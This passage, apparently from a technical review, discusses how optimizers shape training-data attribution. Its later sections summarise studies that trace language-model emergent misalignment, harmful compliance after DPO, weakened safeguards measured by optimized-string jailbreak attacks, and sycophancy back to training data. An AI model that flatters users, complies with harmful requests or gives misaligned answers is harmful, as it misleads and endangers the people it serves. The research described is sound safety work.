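Reducing an example's weight is also different from deleting it. Suppose a model with two parameters starts at $(0,0)$ and trains on two examples with losses $\frac12(\theta_1-1)^2$ and $\frac12(\theta_2-1)^2$. Training to convergence gives $(1,1)$, where both gradients are zero, so the influence function predicts that neither example has any effect. Halving the second example's weight would still give $\theta_2=1$, but deleting the example would leave $\theta_2$ at 0 and the loss on that example at 0.5. Similarly, when a network fits every training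 example exactly, the influence function predicts no effect for any of them, even though deleting one can change what the network learns.

### Replaying the same run

Replaying a training run with one example deleted measures that example's trajectory-specific leave-one-out effect without seed noise. The replay keeps the run's starting parameters and batches, so apart from the deletion, only rounding and similar hardware effects can change the result. Deng and colleagues used such replays to compare AdamW-influence, which tracks a deletion's effect through AdamW's moment estimates, with SGD-influence, which treats the run as if SGD had produced it.

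They trained a small fully connected network (MLP) and a small convolutional network (CNN) on handwritten digits, continued pretraining GPT-2 on WikiText-2, and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on the Alpaca instruction data. They then replayed each digit network's run 200 times and each language model's run 50 times, leaving out a different example each time. The table gives the rank correlation between estimated and true effects, averaged over several hundred queries.

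| Model (training steps) | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP (78) | $10^{-3}$ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| MLP (78) | $10^{-5}$ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| CNN (78) | $10^{-3}$ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| CNN (78) | $10^{-5}$ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 (48) | $10^{-4}$ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| GPT-2 (48) | $10^{-5}$ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama (64) | $6\times10^{-6}$ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| Llama (64) | $5\times10^{-7}$ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

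AdamW-influence is better in every row. Deng and colleagues repeated the digit experiments ten times and the language-model experiments five times, and the gap between the methods always exceeded the spread between repeats. That spread is a baseline for judging whether the matching formula is more accurate, and the Shapley comparison has no such baseline.

The practical advantage of the matching formula varies a lot. For GPT-2 at the lower learning rate, it improves the ranking from mediocre to good. For the CNN at $10^{-3}$, it raises the correlation sixfold, but only to 0.090, which is still too low to be of much use.

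The good results also come from runs with little training. AdamW moves a parameter by at most roughly the learning rate at each step, so 78 steps at $10^{-5}$ change each of the MLP's parameters by no more than about 0.001. At $10^{-6}$, where AdamW-influence reached its highest score of 0.948, the limit is about 0.0001, and the network is practically untrained. The Llama runs used a schedule that raises the learning rate over the first 100 steps, but they lasted only 64 steps, so they never reached the rates in the table.

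AdamW-influence was less accurate on longer training runs. Using longer blocks of text, Deng and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 512 examples and then on 1,024, which doubled the number of steps from 48 to 96. The correlation for AdamW-influence fell from 0.672 to 0.327 at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$, but only from 0.810 to 0.785 at $10^{-5}$. A real fine-tuning run can take thousands of steps, and these experiments give no direct evidence about accuracy at that length.

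### The reverse test

AdamW-influence might have scored higher only because it is a better method in general. To check, Deng and colleagues trained both digit networks with SGD and applied the two formulas again. The ranking reversed. At a learning rate of $10^{-3}$, SGD-influence scored 0.707 on the MLP and 0.808 on the CNN, while AdamW-influence scored 0.047 and 0.036.

This is the study's best evidence that matching the formula to the optimizer matters. It also suggests, indirectly, that the optimizer changes which examples have large effects, because otherwise the better formula probably wouldn't depend on the optimizer. However, how much the match matters depends on the learning rate. For the MLP at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, the formula for the other optimizer still scored 0.833 on both AdamW and SGD runs.

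A direct test would delete the same examples from SGD runs and AdamW runs and correlate the true effects. It would also do this for pairs of AdamW runs with different seeds. Deng and colleagues report neither correlation. Their repeated runs show how steady each method's accuracy is, but not whether the true effects are steady, because two methods can be equally accurate in every run even if the true effects change completely from run to run.

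When Deng and colleagues split SGD-influence's error on the MLP by source, they attributed to optimizer mismatch the part that disappeared when they switched to AdamW-influence. Mismatch accounted for a larger share of the error at low learning rates, yet at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, AdamW-influence improved the MLP's rank correlation by only 10%. These results are compatible because rank correlation depends only on the order of the examples, so SGD-influence can be badly wrong about the size of every effect and still put the examples in nearly the right order.

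The experiments compare only two complete formulas, so they do not show how much each of AdamW's components contributes. Dividing by a fixed preconditioner might achieve much of the gain without tracking the moments.

### A formula for single Adam steps

Ding and colleagues' own attribution method measures effects over an even shorter horizon, one training step at a time. It adapts In-Run Data Shapley, an existing method for SGD that treats each step as a separate game. The players are the examples in the batch, and the payoff is the change that step causes in the loss on a validation example $z'$. An example's total value is the sum of its values over all steps.

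Under SGD, each example's share is to first order a dot product, as in TracIn, but Adam's step does not divide up so easily. Ding and colleagues hold the optimizer state from the previous step fixed and credit $z$ with the Adam step that its own gradient would produce. After they drop higher powers of the gradient, the change in loss credited to $z$ is

$$\phi_z^{(t)} \approx -\eta_t\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z')\cdot\frac{\beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)}{(1-\beta_1^t)\big(\sqrt{\hat v_{t-1}}+\epsilon\big)}.$$

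The term with $\nabla\ell(\theta_t,z)$ is the example's gradient after preconditioning. The term with $m_{t-1}$ comes from earlier batches and is the same for every example in the current batch. A marginal contribution is ordinarily the difference between the step with $z$ and the step without it, so this term would cancel, because both steps contain the old momentum. Keeping the term doesn't affect how examples rank within a batch, but it can change how examples from different batches rank against each other.

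The formula also omits any effect an example has on later steps through either moment. In the earlier single-parameter case, it would count the spike's immediate effect on the parameter but not how the spike reduced the effect of later examples.

The paper reports a correlation above 0.99 between this kind of score and "ground-truth" contributions, measured as the change in validation loss after an explicit one-step Adam update. This confirms that a linear approximation is accurate over a single step, but does not test whether the scores predict the outcome of retraining.

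The paper's correlations for SGD-based scores are 0.11 in the abstract, 0.74 in the introduction and 0.84 in the results section. The 0.74 and 0.84 figures both compare the SGD formula with the true effects of single Adam steps. They may differ because of different learning rates, since the formula's accuracy varied with the learning rate. The 0.11 most likely comes from another experiment in the paper, which compares scores from two separate runs, one with SGD and one with Adam.

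If so, using the wrong formula for one step of a given run reduces agreement relatively little, and agreement falls sharply only when the runs themselves differ. Two runs can diverge because of their optimizers or their seeds, so this comparison needs a same-optimizer baseline as much as the retraining experiment does.

The method is practical because it is fast. For a layer of a neural network, an example's gradient is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal passed back to it, so software can calculate the dot products without storing a gradient for each example. Training GPT-2 with this calculation ran at 95% of normal speed. The fast version had a correlation of 0.98 with the fuller formula overall, but only 0.75 in a test on the first ten steps, when Adam's steps are least regular.

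### Finding the source of a paraphrase

Ding and colleagues also tested whether the scores can trace a text to its source. They trained DistilGPT-2, a language model with 82 million parameters, on part of WikiText-2. They picked a training text, had another language model write variants of it, and used each variant as the query. The table shows the average rank of the original among about 1,000 training texts, where 1 is best and random guessing would average about 500.

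| Query | In-run Shapley, Adam | In-run Shapley, SGD | Influence function | Keyword search (BM25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial copy | 3.4 | 166.4 | 140.8 | 1.0 |
| Mild paraphrase | 6.6 | 150.0 | 151.8 | 1.4 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 96.6 | 192.6 | 152.6 | 169.8 |
| Similar topic, different facts | 69.4 | 233.0 | 150.4 | 328.4 |

The Adam scores are far better than the SGD scores in every row. They also beat keyword search on heavy paraphrases and similar topics, while keyword search did slightly better on partial copies and mild paraphrases, which keep more of the original wording. But a good rank does not establish responsibility, because the test assumes that the original text is the one most responsible for the model's behaviour on the variant, and no model was retrained without that text to check. For a heavy paraphrase, other articles on the same subject might matter more. The paper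 gives no spread for these averages. It also does not make clear whether the SGD scores come from a model trained with SGD, in which case the quality of the model could also affect the ranks.

The SGD scores did poorly on partial copies, even though a near-copy of the query should have a very similar gradient. But the dot product also grows with the norm of the training example's gradient, so an unrelated text with a large gradient can score higher than the true source. *OptiSelect* cites work in which attribution scores without Adam's rescaling tended to retrieve long examples with large gradients instead of the influential ones.

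## Experiments on which kinds of example each optimizer favours

Retraining can show that an example matters more under one optimizer than another, but it can't show what the favoured examples have in common. The clearest evidence of what they share comes from training sets where some kinds of example are much rarer than others. Plain gradient descent learns the rare kinds slowly, while Adam is much less sensitive to how rare they are.

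### Rare words

In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text with SGD and with Adam. They sorted the tokens (the words and word fragments that the model predicts) by frequency, split the data into ten groups of about equal size, and tracked the loss on each group. SGD made little or no progress on the groups with the rarest tokens, while Adam made progress on all ten. Rare tokens together make up a large share of the text, so SGD's average loss was higher too.

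To test whether frequency was the cause, Kunstner and colleagues gave an image task the same imbalance. On ordinary handwritten digits, gradient descent and Adam both bring the training loss to zero. They then added about 10,000 classes of five images each, made by copying digits and adding a barcode in one corner, so that half of the images belonged to classes a thousand times rarer than the original ten. Gradient descent made almost no progress on that half, while Adam learned both halves. Every step used the full batch, so small batches missing the rare classes can't explain the difference.

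Sign descent, which moves every parameter by the same amount against the sign of its gradient, did about as well as Adam. Adding momentum to gradient descent, or keeping the overall length of its steps constant, helped less. Adam's advantage over gradient descent therefore seems to come mainly from rescaling each parameter's update separately.

A toy problem shows why. Suppose that class $k$ makes up a fraction $\pi_k$ of the data and has its own parameter $w_k$, with loss $\frac12 w_k^2$. Gradient descent on the average loss gives

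$$w_k(t) = (1-\eta\,\pi_k)^t\, w_k(0),$$

so rare classes shrink slowly, and a learning rate large enough for them would make the common classes diverge. Sign descent moves every $w_k$ by $\eta$ per step, whatever $\pi_k$ is. For a simple linear classifier, Kunstner and colleagues prove that the loss on class $k$ falls like $1/(\pi_k t)$ under gradient flow, but exponentially under continuous-time sign descent, at a rate that does not depend on $\pi_k$.

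The toy problem suggests that an individual rare example does not have more influence under Adam, though the paper does not use it for this purpose. The version here has 10,000 examples, five of them in a rare class whose parameter starts at 1. Training runs for 1,000 steps, with a learning rate of 1 for gradient descent and 0.001 for sign descent. The table shows how much the final loss on the rare class rises after a deletion, with the factor $1/n$ left unchanged.

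| Deleted examples | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| One of the five | 0.041 | 0 |
| All five | 0.316 | 0.500 |

Under sign descent, the five examples matter more as a group, but removing any one of them has no effect, because the other four still determine the sign. As with duplicate examples, a leave-one-out search would miss all five.

Adam with small batches falls between these cases. If each batch holds one example, the average gradient on $w_k$ is proportional to $\pi_k$, but the root-mean-square gradient is proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_k}$. Adam roughly divides the first by the second, so it learns the class at a speed proportional to $\sqrt{\pi_k}$. It would learn a class a hundred times rarer at a tenth of the speed, compared with a hundredth under SGD. Deleting one of a class's several examples would slow learning of that class by about half as much, proportionally,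 as under SGD. This assumes that the class occurs often enough for Adam's second-moment estimate to average over several occurrences.

### Rare facts and Muon

Muon, which sets all the nonzero singular values of each update matrix to 1, can spread learning more evenly than Adam. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, trained a language model with 160 million parameters on invented biographies of more than 200,000 people. A few people appeared very often and most appeared rarely, following a power law. The model then had to answer questions about details such as birthdays and employers. SGD with momentum, Adam and Muon all reached nearly perfect accuracy on the people who appeared most often. SGD struggled on the rarest people, Adam did better, and Muon did clearly better than Adam, with less variation between runs.

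Muon's improvement over Adam came mostly from the feed-forward layers and the value and output matrices of the attention layers, which earlier research had identified as the places where a transformer stores facts. In a separate test on web text, the validation loss after 10,000 steps was 3.92 with Adam throughout and 3.57 with Muon throughout. Using Muon only for those parts gave 3.59, while using it only for the query and key matrices, which control where attention goes, gave 3.89. The same pattern appeared on the biographies.

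Wang, Zhang and colleagues explain this with a simplified memory, a single matrix that maps a vector for each question to a vector for its answer. Each fact contributes one term to the gradient, and at the start of training the size of that term is proportional to the fact's frequency. If the vectors for different facts are perpendicular, these frequencies are approximately the gradient's singular values. Muon replaces all the singular values with 1, which removes the differences in frequency from the update.

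For example, if 200 of 1,000 facts fill 80% of the data, each common fact appears 16 times as often as a rare one. A single gradient descent step long enough to give the common facts a probability of 99% leaves the rare ones at 0.2%, while a single Muon step brings all of them to about 99%. The vectors for 3,000 real facts in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model were close to perpendicular, which makes the assumption plausible.

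Sign descent, which stands in for Adam here, learns facts evenly if each fact's vectors use their own coordinates, but can learn them very unevenly if facts share coordinates. This may reconcile two findings that seem to conflict. Kunstner and colleagues proved that frequency does not affect sign descent in a model where each class has its own input coordinate. *Muon in Associative Memory Learning* (2026) reports that plain sign descent failed to learn low-frequency knowledge in a simulated memory, while Muon succeeded.

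However, Muon does not always do better than Adam. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, found that Muon learned both rare and frequent tokens faster than Adam on a set of simple children's stories. But when they fine-tuned a language model to judge how pairs of sentences relate, Adam did better than Muon on the group of examples the model handled worst, and on photographs of faces the two were about equal. Their theory also limits the advantage to early training. In a linear model with squared loss, a simplified Muon learns every component of the data at the same speed until that component is fitted, while gradient descent learns the dominant components first, but both reach the same solution.

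Batch size matters as well. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, show that noise from small batches can restore gradient descent's preference for strong features. Let $a$ be the remaining error on one feature and $s$ the standard deviation of the noise in its gradient. Without noise, a simplified Muon without momentum uses only the sign of $a$. With normally distributed noise, the average push is

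$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{sign}(a+\text{noise})\big] = \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{a}{s\sqrt2}\right).$$

If two features have errors of $3s$ and $6s$, both get a push of nearly 1. If the errors are $0.1s$ and $0.2s$, the pushes are 0.08 and 0.16, so the stronger feature gets twice the push, as it would under gradient descent. Consistent with this, smaller batches gave representations with fewer effective dimensions in vision and language models. Rare facts may therefore lose part of their advantage under Muon when batches are small. The calculation omits momentum, however, which should average out some of the noise.

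### Simple cues and richer features

An optimizer can also affect what a model learns from an example that contains more than one cue to its label. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared SGD and Adam on data with spurious cues, which are features that predict the label in the training set but not elsewhere. In one task, images of the digit 0 had a red patch in the corner, and images of 1 and 2 had a green patch. Swapping the colours at test time showed how far the network relied on the patch.

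In another task, each image showed a handwritten digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always determined the label, and the digit matched the label 95% of the time. A third task used binary strings, where a complex rule always predicted the label and a simple one often did.

| Test | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Digits with patch colours swapped | 66.6% | 86% |
| Digit above photograph, worst group | 0.8% | 14.2% |
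| The same, after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |
| Binary strings | 89.6% | 97.9% |

Adam did better each time and also had higher worst-group accuracy on four standard benchmarks of real images and text. But its accuracy in the second task was only 14.2%, so the Adam-trained network still followed the digit most of the time when the two clues disagreed. Accuracy was much higher after retraining the last layer, which shows that both networks had learned something about the photographs that they were not using.

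The theory behind these results concerns a two-layer network whose inputs have two informative coordinates. A simple rule based on the first coordinate is fairly accurate, and adding the second improves it. Under gradient descent, every neuron aligns with the first coordinate. Sign descent moves the weights on both coordinates by equal amounts, so the weaker signal in the second still affects what the network learns.

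In contrast to these results, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, found a case where SGD protected a model against a spurious cue better than Adam and Muon did. They added one bright pixel to each image of a handwritten digit, at a position that indicated the label, so the digit and the pixel each predicted the label perfectly during training. When the two disagreed at test time, the network trained with SGD followed the digit more often, and the network trained with Muon followed the pixel more often. At its best point in training, SGD also relied less on the pixel than Adam did. When they made the pixel brighter, Muon did better than SGD.

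The two studies agree if SGD learns the strongest feature first, while Muon and Adam learn strong and weak features at closer to the same time. SGD would then do well when the intended feature is stronger than the spurious cue and badly when it is weaker. A network can therefore learn about digits from a set of images under one optimizer and about pixels from the same images under another. Deleting an image might then affect the two networks differently, even if both fit it equally well.

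Another experiment by Dragutinović and colleagues bears on how far an example's influence spreads. They trained a network to convert four numbers from seven input formats to seven output formats, but showed it only two output formats for each input format. With SGD, the network learned the shared rule and also handled the unseen combinations. With the simplified Muon, it fitted the training combinations just as well but failed on the unseen ones. Examples of one combination evidently helped with others under SGD, while under the simplified Muon their effect appears to have stayed mostly within their own combination. The researchers did not delete examples to measure this directly.

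### Memorization

Learning each combination separately is close to memorization, and Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, suggest that Muon generally tends to memorize. They pretrained a small GPT-2 model with AdamW and with Muon, then fine-tuned each on smaller data sets. The Muon model had the lower loss after pretraining but could lose that advantage after fine-tuning on mathematics. In an experiment with synthetic text, Muon memorized more readily than AdamW, which may make it worse at finding patterns in a small data set.

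Liu and colleagues also found that a model forgets less of its pretraining when it is fine-tuned with the same optimizer. How much influence the pretraining examples keep may therefore depend on the combination of pretraining and fine-tuning optimizers. The amount of pretraining data matters too. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) finds that Muon does better than AdamW after fine-tuning when pretraining was short, but worse when it was long enough.

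Some preferences hold across optimizers. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* (2026) trained models on arithmetic problems, some with wrong answers. The models memorized the wrong answers faster than the right ones under Adam, AdamW and Muon, and the gap was larger when wrong answers were rarer.

### Choosing data to suit the optimizer

If optimizers favour different examples, a developer might choose training data to suit the optimizer. Adam-aware selection goes back to LESS, a 2024 method by Xia, Malladi and colleagues for choosing instruction data. As Deng and colleagues describe it, LESS adapts single-step influence scores to Adam and works offline, meaning it takes scores from a completed run, picks a subset of the data and trains again on it.

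*OptiSelect* selects data during the run itself and compares five optimizers. At each step it reads twice as many texts as the batch needs, scores them, and fills the batch mostly with high scorers. The score of a candidate $z$ is

$$U(z) = \eta\;\mathcal{O}(g_z)\cdot g_V \;-\; \eta^2 k\;\mathcal{O}(g_z)\cdot \bar G.$$

Here $g_z$ is the candidate's gradient, $g_V$ is the average gradient on a target set, and $\mathcal{O}$ is the transformation the optimizer applies to a gradient, with the optimizer's state held fixed. The first term is a one-step TracIn score that includes this transformation. The second lowers the score of candidates that resemble the $k$ texts already chosen, whose average transformed gradient is $\bar G$.

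For AdamW, $\mathcal{O}$ divides each entry of the gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon$, which favours texts with large gradients on parameters whose gradients are usually small. AdEMAMix, which adds a slower average of past gradients to AdamW, has the same $\mathcal{O}$. Sophia divides by an estimate of curvature instead.

Selection helps only if the scores differ. When the scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma_U$, keeping the better half lowers the target loss by about $0.80\,\sigma_U$ more per step than choosing at random. Keeping the best quarter would raise this to $1.27\,\sigma_U$, but the gain per text read would fall from $0.40\,\sigma_U$ to $0.32\,\sigma_U$, which is why *OptiSelect* reads only twice as many texts as it uses.

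Lion's scores differ very little between candidates. Lion takes the sign of $\beta m + (1-\beta)g_z$, and the running average $m$ usually determines the result. With $\beta = 0.9$ and $m = 0.01$ on some parameter, a candidate changes the sign only if its gradient there is below −0.09. All other candidates give the same sign on that parameter. *OptiSelect* proves that the variance of the scores shrinks exponentially as the running average becomes more dominant.

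An idealized Muon ignores part of each candidate for a different reason. Suppose the running average is a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 1. Muon turns both entries into 1, so a candidate that slightly changes only the diagonal leaves the update unchanged and gets a first-order score of zero. Only the part of a candidate that would rotate the update contributes to its score.

The theory ranks AdamW's scores above SGD's because they have a larger variance, but dividing every gradient by 0.001 would multiply all scores by a thousand without changing which texts rank highest. The AdamW score also holds the second moment $v$ fixed, so it omits the slower effects through $v$ described earlier.

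### Gains at two model sizes

*OptiSelect* trained models with 124 million parameters on 4.2 billion tokens of filtered web text, and models with 720 million parameters on 14 billion tokens. The target set came from five benchmarks of science and common-sense questions. The table shows the loss on the correct answers to held-out questions from the same benchmarks, and how much selection lowered it.

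| Optimizer | 124M: loss without selection | Gain | 720M: loss without selection | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdEMAMix | 3.410 | 0.135 | 3.004 | 0.096 |
| AdamW | 3.361 | 0.119 | 2.995 | 0.104 |
| Sophia | 3.486 | 0.028 | 3.049 | 0.023 |
| Lion | 3.417 | 0.018 | 3.018 | −0.004 |
| D-Muon (a version of Muon) | 3.455 | −0.015 | 2.993 | 0.049 |

Lion's tiny gains fit the theory. Sophia's fit less well, because the theory groups Sophia with AdamW but its gains were only about a quarter of AdamW's. The theorem doesn't apply directly to Muon, because the experiments used an approximation that takes less compute and does not discard the diagonal changes in the example above. The theorem therefore can't explain why D-Muon gained so little.

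Each result comes from a single random seed, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 could be noise. The gains of about 0.1 for AdamW and AdEMAMix are more convincing because they appear at both sizes. However, selection reads two tokens for every one it trains on, and standard training on all of those tokens did better for all five optimizers.

The most awkward result is that an optimizer's own score did not always select the best training data for it. When AdamW trained the model, AdamW's score selected the best data, and the scores of Lion and Sophia were hardly better than no selection. But when D-Muon trained the model, AdamW's score again worked best, by a clear margin, and even untransformed gradients selected better data than D-Muon's own score.

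The experiments do not distinguish between several possible explanations. The approximation used to save compute may describe Muon's updates poorly, the result may be specific to the one seed used, or a score that accurately predicts the next step may be a poor guide to the loss at the end of training.

### How far ahead a score should look

Deng and colleagues tested the last possibility for AdamW by varying how far ahead their score looks. At step $t$, their method takes a random set of candidates and estimates how deleting each one would change the parameters $K$ steps later. The score is

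$$s^{(K)}_t(z) = \nabla\ell(\theta_t, z')\cdot\dot\theta_{t+K+1}(z),$$

where $z'$ is a validation example and $\dot\theta$ is the parameter change that AdamW-influence predicts. A high score means that deleting the candidate would raise the validation loss, so the method keeps the highest scorers. At $K=0$ it considers only the immediate step, and at the largest $K$ it looks ahead to the end of training.

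They compared this online selection with an offline version that scored the data over a whole completed run. The tests used the two digit networks and the Llama model from their replay experiments, with two instruction data sets for Llama. In all four settings, online selection with the AdamW formula beat online selection with the SGD formula, and it matched or beat the offline version. The horizons were short, at ten and five steps for the digit networks and two for Llama.

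For one of the digit networks, they tried horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 25 steps. The best was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. Since 25 was the longest they tried, a longer horizon might have worked better at the lowest rate. Their explanation is that a longer horizon captures more of an example's later effect but also accumulates error, which takes longer to outweigh the benefit at low learning rates.

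This explanation may not fully account for the comparison with offline selection. Online selection also adapts to what the current model has not yet learned, whereas offline scores come from a run that used different data. An offline method could therefore perform worse even if its scores were perfectly accurate for the completed run.

### Useful data and responsible data

A selection score only has to put good candidates above the cutoff, so mistakes among the rejected ones don't affect the selection. Suppose four texts would lower the target loss by 3, 2, −1 and −6, and a score gives them 3, 2, −6 and −1. The two highest-scoring texts are the right ones to select. But a developer who used the same scores to find the most harmful text would pick the third instead of the fourth.

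*OptiSelect* also penalizes similar texts, so if two texts teach the same bad habit, choosing one lowers the score of the other. That makes sense when filling a batch, but if both end up in the training data, both may have contributed to the habit.

A formula that predicts the effects of deleting examples well often also selects good training data. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the formula that matched the optimizer did both better. But good selection alone is not evidence that a formula matches the optimizer, because in the D-Muon result AdamW's score selected the best data for a model trained with a different optimizer. *OptiSelect* did not delete individual texts and replay the run, so it is unknown whether AdamW's score or Muon's own would better identify the texts responsible for what that model learned.

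## Tracing unwanted dispositions of language models to their training data

The selection experiments scored texts against a loss on known answers. A disposition has no set of correct answers, so to trace one, researchers first need a way to measure it as a number. They then score the training examples against that measure and retrain without the highest-scoring ones to see whether the behaviour changes.

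*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) was the first large attempt to trace language models' responses to their training data. It applied influence functions to four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters, approximating the Hessian with EK-FAC, which builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices. The scores were not checked by retraining, but against the counterfactual that Bae and colleagues had proposed, in which the model stays close to its present parameters. The models were pretrained models rather than the finished assistant, so the results concern which texts made the model able to give a response, not why the assistant prefers it.

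### Which bad advice makes a model misaligned

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether some bad examples cause more of it than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice. They used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. A second model then rated the fine-tuned model's responses, ten to each of 44 questions, for alignment with human values.

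Those ratings also defined the query. If $a_k$ is the rating of response $y_k$ to a question $x$, and $\bar a$ is the average rating for that question, the query's gradient is roughly

$$\sum_k (\bar a - a_k)\,\nabla \log p_\theta(y_k \mid x).$$

Misaligned responses get a positive sign and aligned ones a negative sign, so features that all the responses share, such as being in English, tend to cancel out.

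The model trained on all the advice gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed this. Removing the fifth with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered the rate to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Each figure averages 12 retrainings. WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful text is, predicted these differences much less accurately than the EK-FAC scores did.

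Paulo and colleagues trained with Adam, but their scores don't account for Adam's moments, the learning rates or the batch order. A simpler score, the cosine similarity between gradients at the last checkpoint, did almost as well as EK-FAC. Optimizer mismatch therefore did not prevent a useful ranking, but two features of the test made it easier for the scores to do well. The test removed 1,180 examples at a time, so errors in individual scores could average out. The retrainings also used three different data orders, so they measured the examples' average effects rather than their effects in the original run.

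The ranking depended strongly on the model. Scores from different seeds of the same model had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Correlations between different models were mostly 0.3 to 0.6 for advice about cars and sometimes negative for career and education advice. Scores from another model also worked less well for filtering OLMo's data.

### Harmful compliance and weakened safeguards

Unwanted behaviour that arises naturally is a more realistic test case than behaviour produced by a data set built to cause harm. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B before and after direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses and makes the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, if they ended with a formatting instruction such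 as a word limit.

Their main method uses activations, the internal numbers a network computes as it reads a text. They averaged the difference in activations between complying and refusing responses to get a direction they call a probe. They then ranked the 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference in activations between the accepted and rejected responses matched the probe. In the highest-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. Removing the top 30,000 pairs and repeating DPO lowered the rate of harmful responses by 63%.

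They also tried LESS, with gradients rescaled by Adam's preconditioner. It did better than the probe at the smallest removal size but worse at 30,000 pairs. The Adam state came from a separate LoRA run on 5% of the data, not from the DPO run that produced the behaviour, so this comparison doesn't cleanly test whether including the optimizer helps.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for ordinary-looking data that weakens a model's safeguards. They compared the gradients of 939,343 instruction examples with those of unsafe responses, using only the last four blocks of a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients best matched those of the unsafe responses and fine-tuned other models on the rest. The table gives the success rate of an attack that adds an optimized string to a harmful request.

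| Model | All data | Random fifth removed | Fifth chosen by a language-model judge removed | Fifth chosen by gradients removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

The scores came from a model other than the four, so they could not reflect the optimizer state of those runs. The data they were used to select still mattered to all four. Much of the removed data looks harmless, including simple coding tasks and transcripts in which a program crashed, though Reddy and colleagues do not claim that these features cause the damage.

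### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a tendency to flatter users or to give way to them when they are wrong. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, represent such a trait as a direction $w$ in a model's activations. If $h(x';\theta)$ are the activations on a test text $x'$, the score of a training example is

$$\nabla_\theta\big[w\cdot h(x';\theta)\big]^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(\theta, z),$$

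up to sign. It is an influence function that targets the trait and not the wording of one particular response. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on four data sets, each half harmful and half benign, then removed high scorers and retrained. On sycophancy, this score did better than ordinary influence functions in every setting.

For two of the data sets, a simpler score did better still. It subtracts the activations of the response the model would have given anyway from those of the training response, and measures the difference along $w$. Computing it requires no gradients or training run, so the ranking is the same whether the developer trains with SGD, Adam or Muon. If the responsible examples differ between optimizers, the ranking can't be right for all of them.

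Studies of real training pipelines have so far traced sycophancy to training stages rather than individual examples. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) measured it at 13 checkpoints from five model families. Base models largely lacked the tendency to drop a stated answer when the user objects, but every model had it after post-training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) compared training data with a sycophancy direction in three models and found that preference data, which many people blame for this behaviour, scored higher than supervised fine-tuning data only for OLMo 3. Such a comparison measures how sycophantic the model represents the data as being, which may differ from how much the data change the model.

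According to *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, Anthropic found in 2025 that certain data sets had caused its model Claude to present details from fictional stories about misaligned AI as real.

### When removing the data changes nothing

Some dispositions may not come from a small set of examples. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B on about 25,000 documents and examined seven habits that appeared, such as presenting both sides of every issue or telling users that their feelings are valid. They removed the 10% or 25% of documents that various methods scored highest. For most habits, this worked no better than removing documents at random. Refusing harmful requests was the main exception.

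Mismatch is unlikely to be the main reason for these failures, because a language model that read and rated the documents also failed. Fine-tuning on coding problems alone also produced most of the habits, though not refusal. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned an assistant persona in an earlier stage, and that almost any fine-tuning data would bring it out. If so, the responsible examples are in the data from that earlier stage, and scoring only the fine-tuning data would not identify them.

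They first checked their methods on a mixture of 6,000 harmful financial answers and 6,000 benign conversations, removing half of the documents each time.

| Method | Harmful documents removed | Misaligned responses after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | – | 18.7% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.2% |
| Activations | 67.6% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76.4% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97.3% | 0.0% |

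EK-FAC found more of the harmful documents than the activation method did, but removing the documents it selected had much less effect. Counting the harmful documents a method finds is therefore a poor substitute for retraining. EK-FAC did much better in Paulo and colleagues' experiments, where every example was harmful and the task was to find the worst ones.

### How the wrong optimizer could mislead a search

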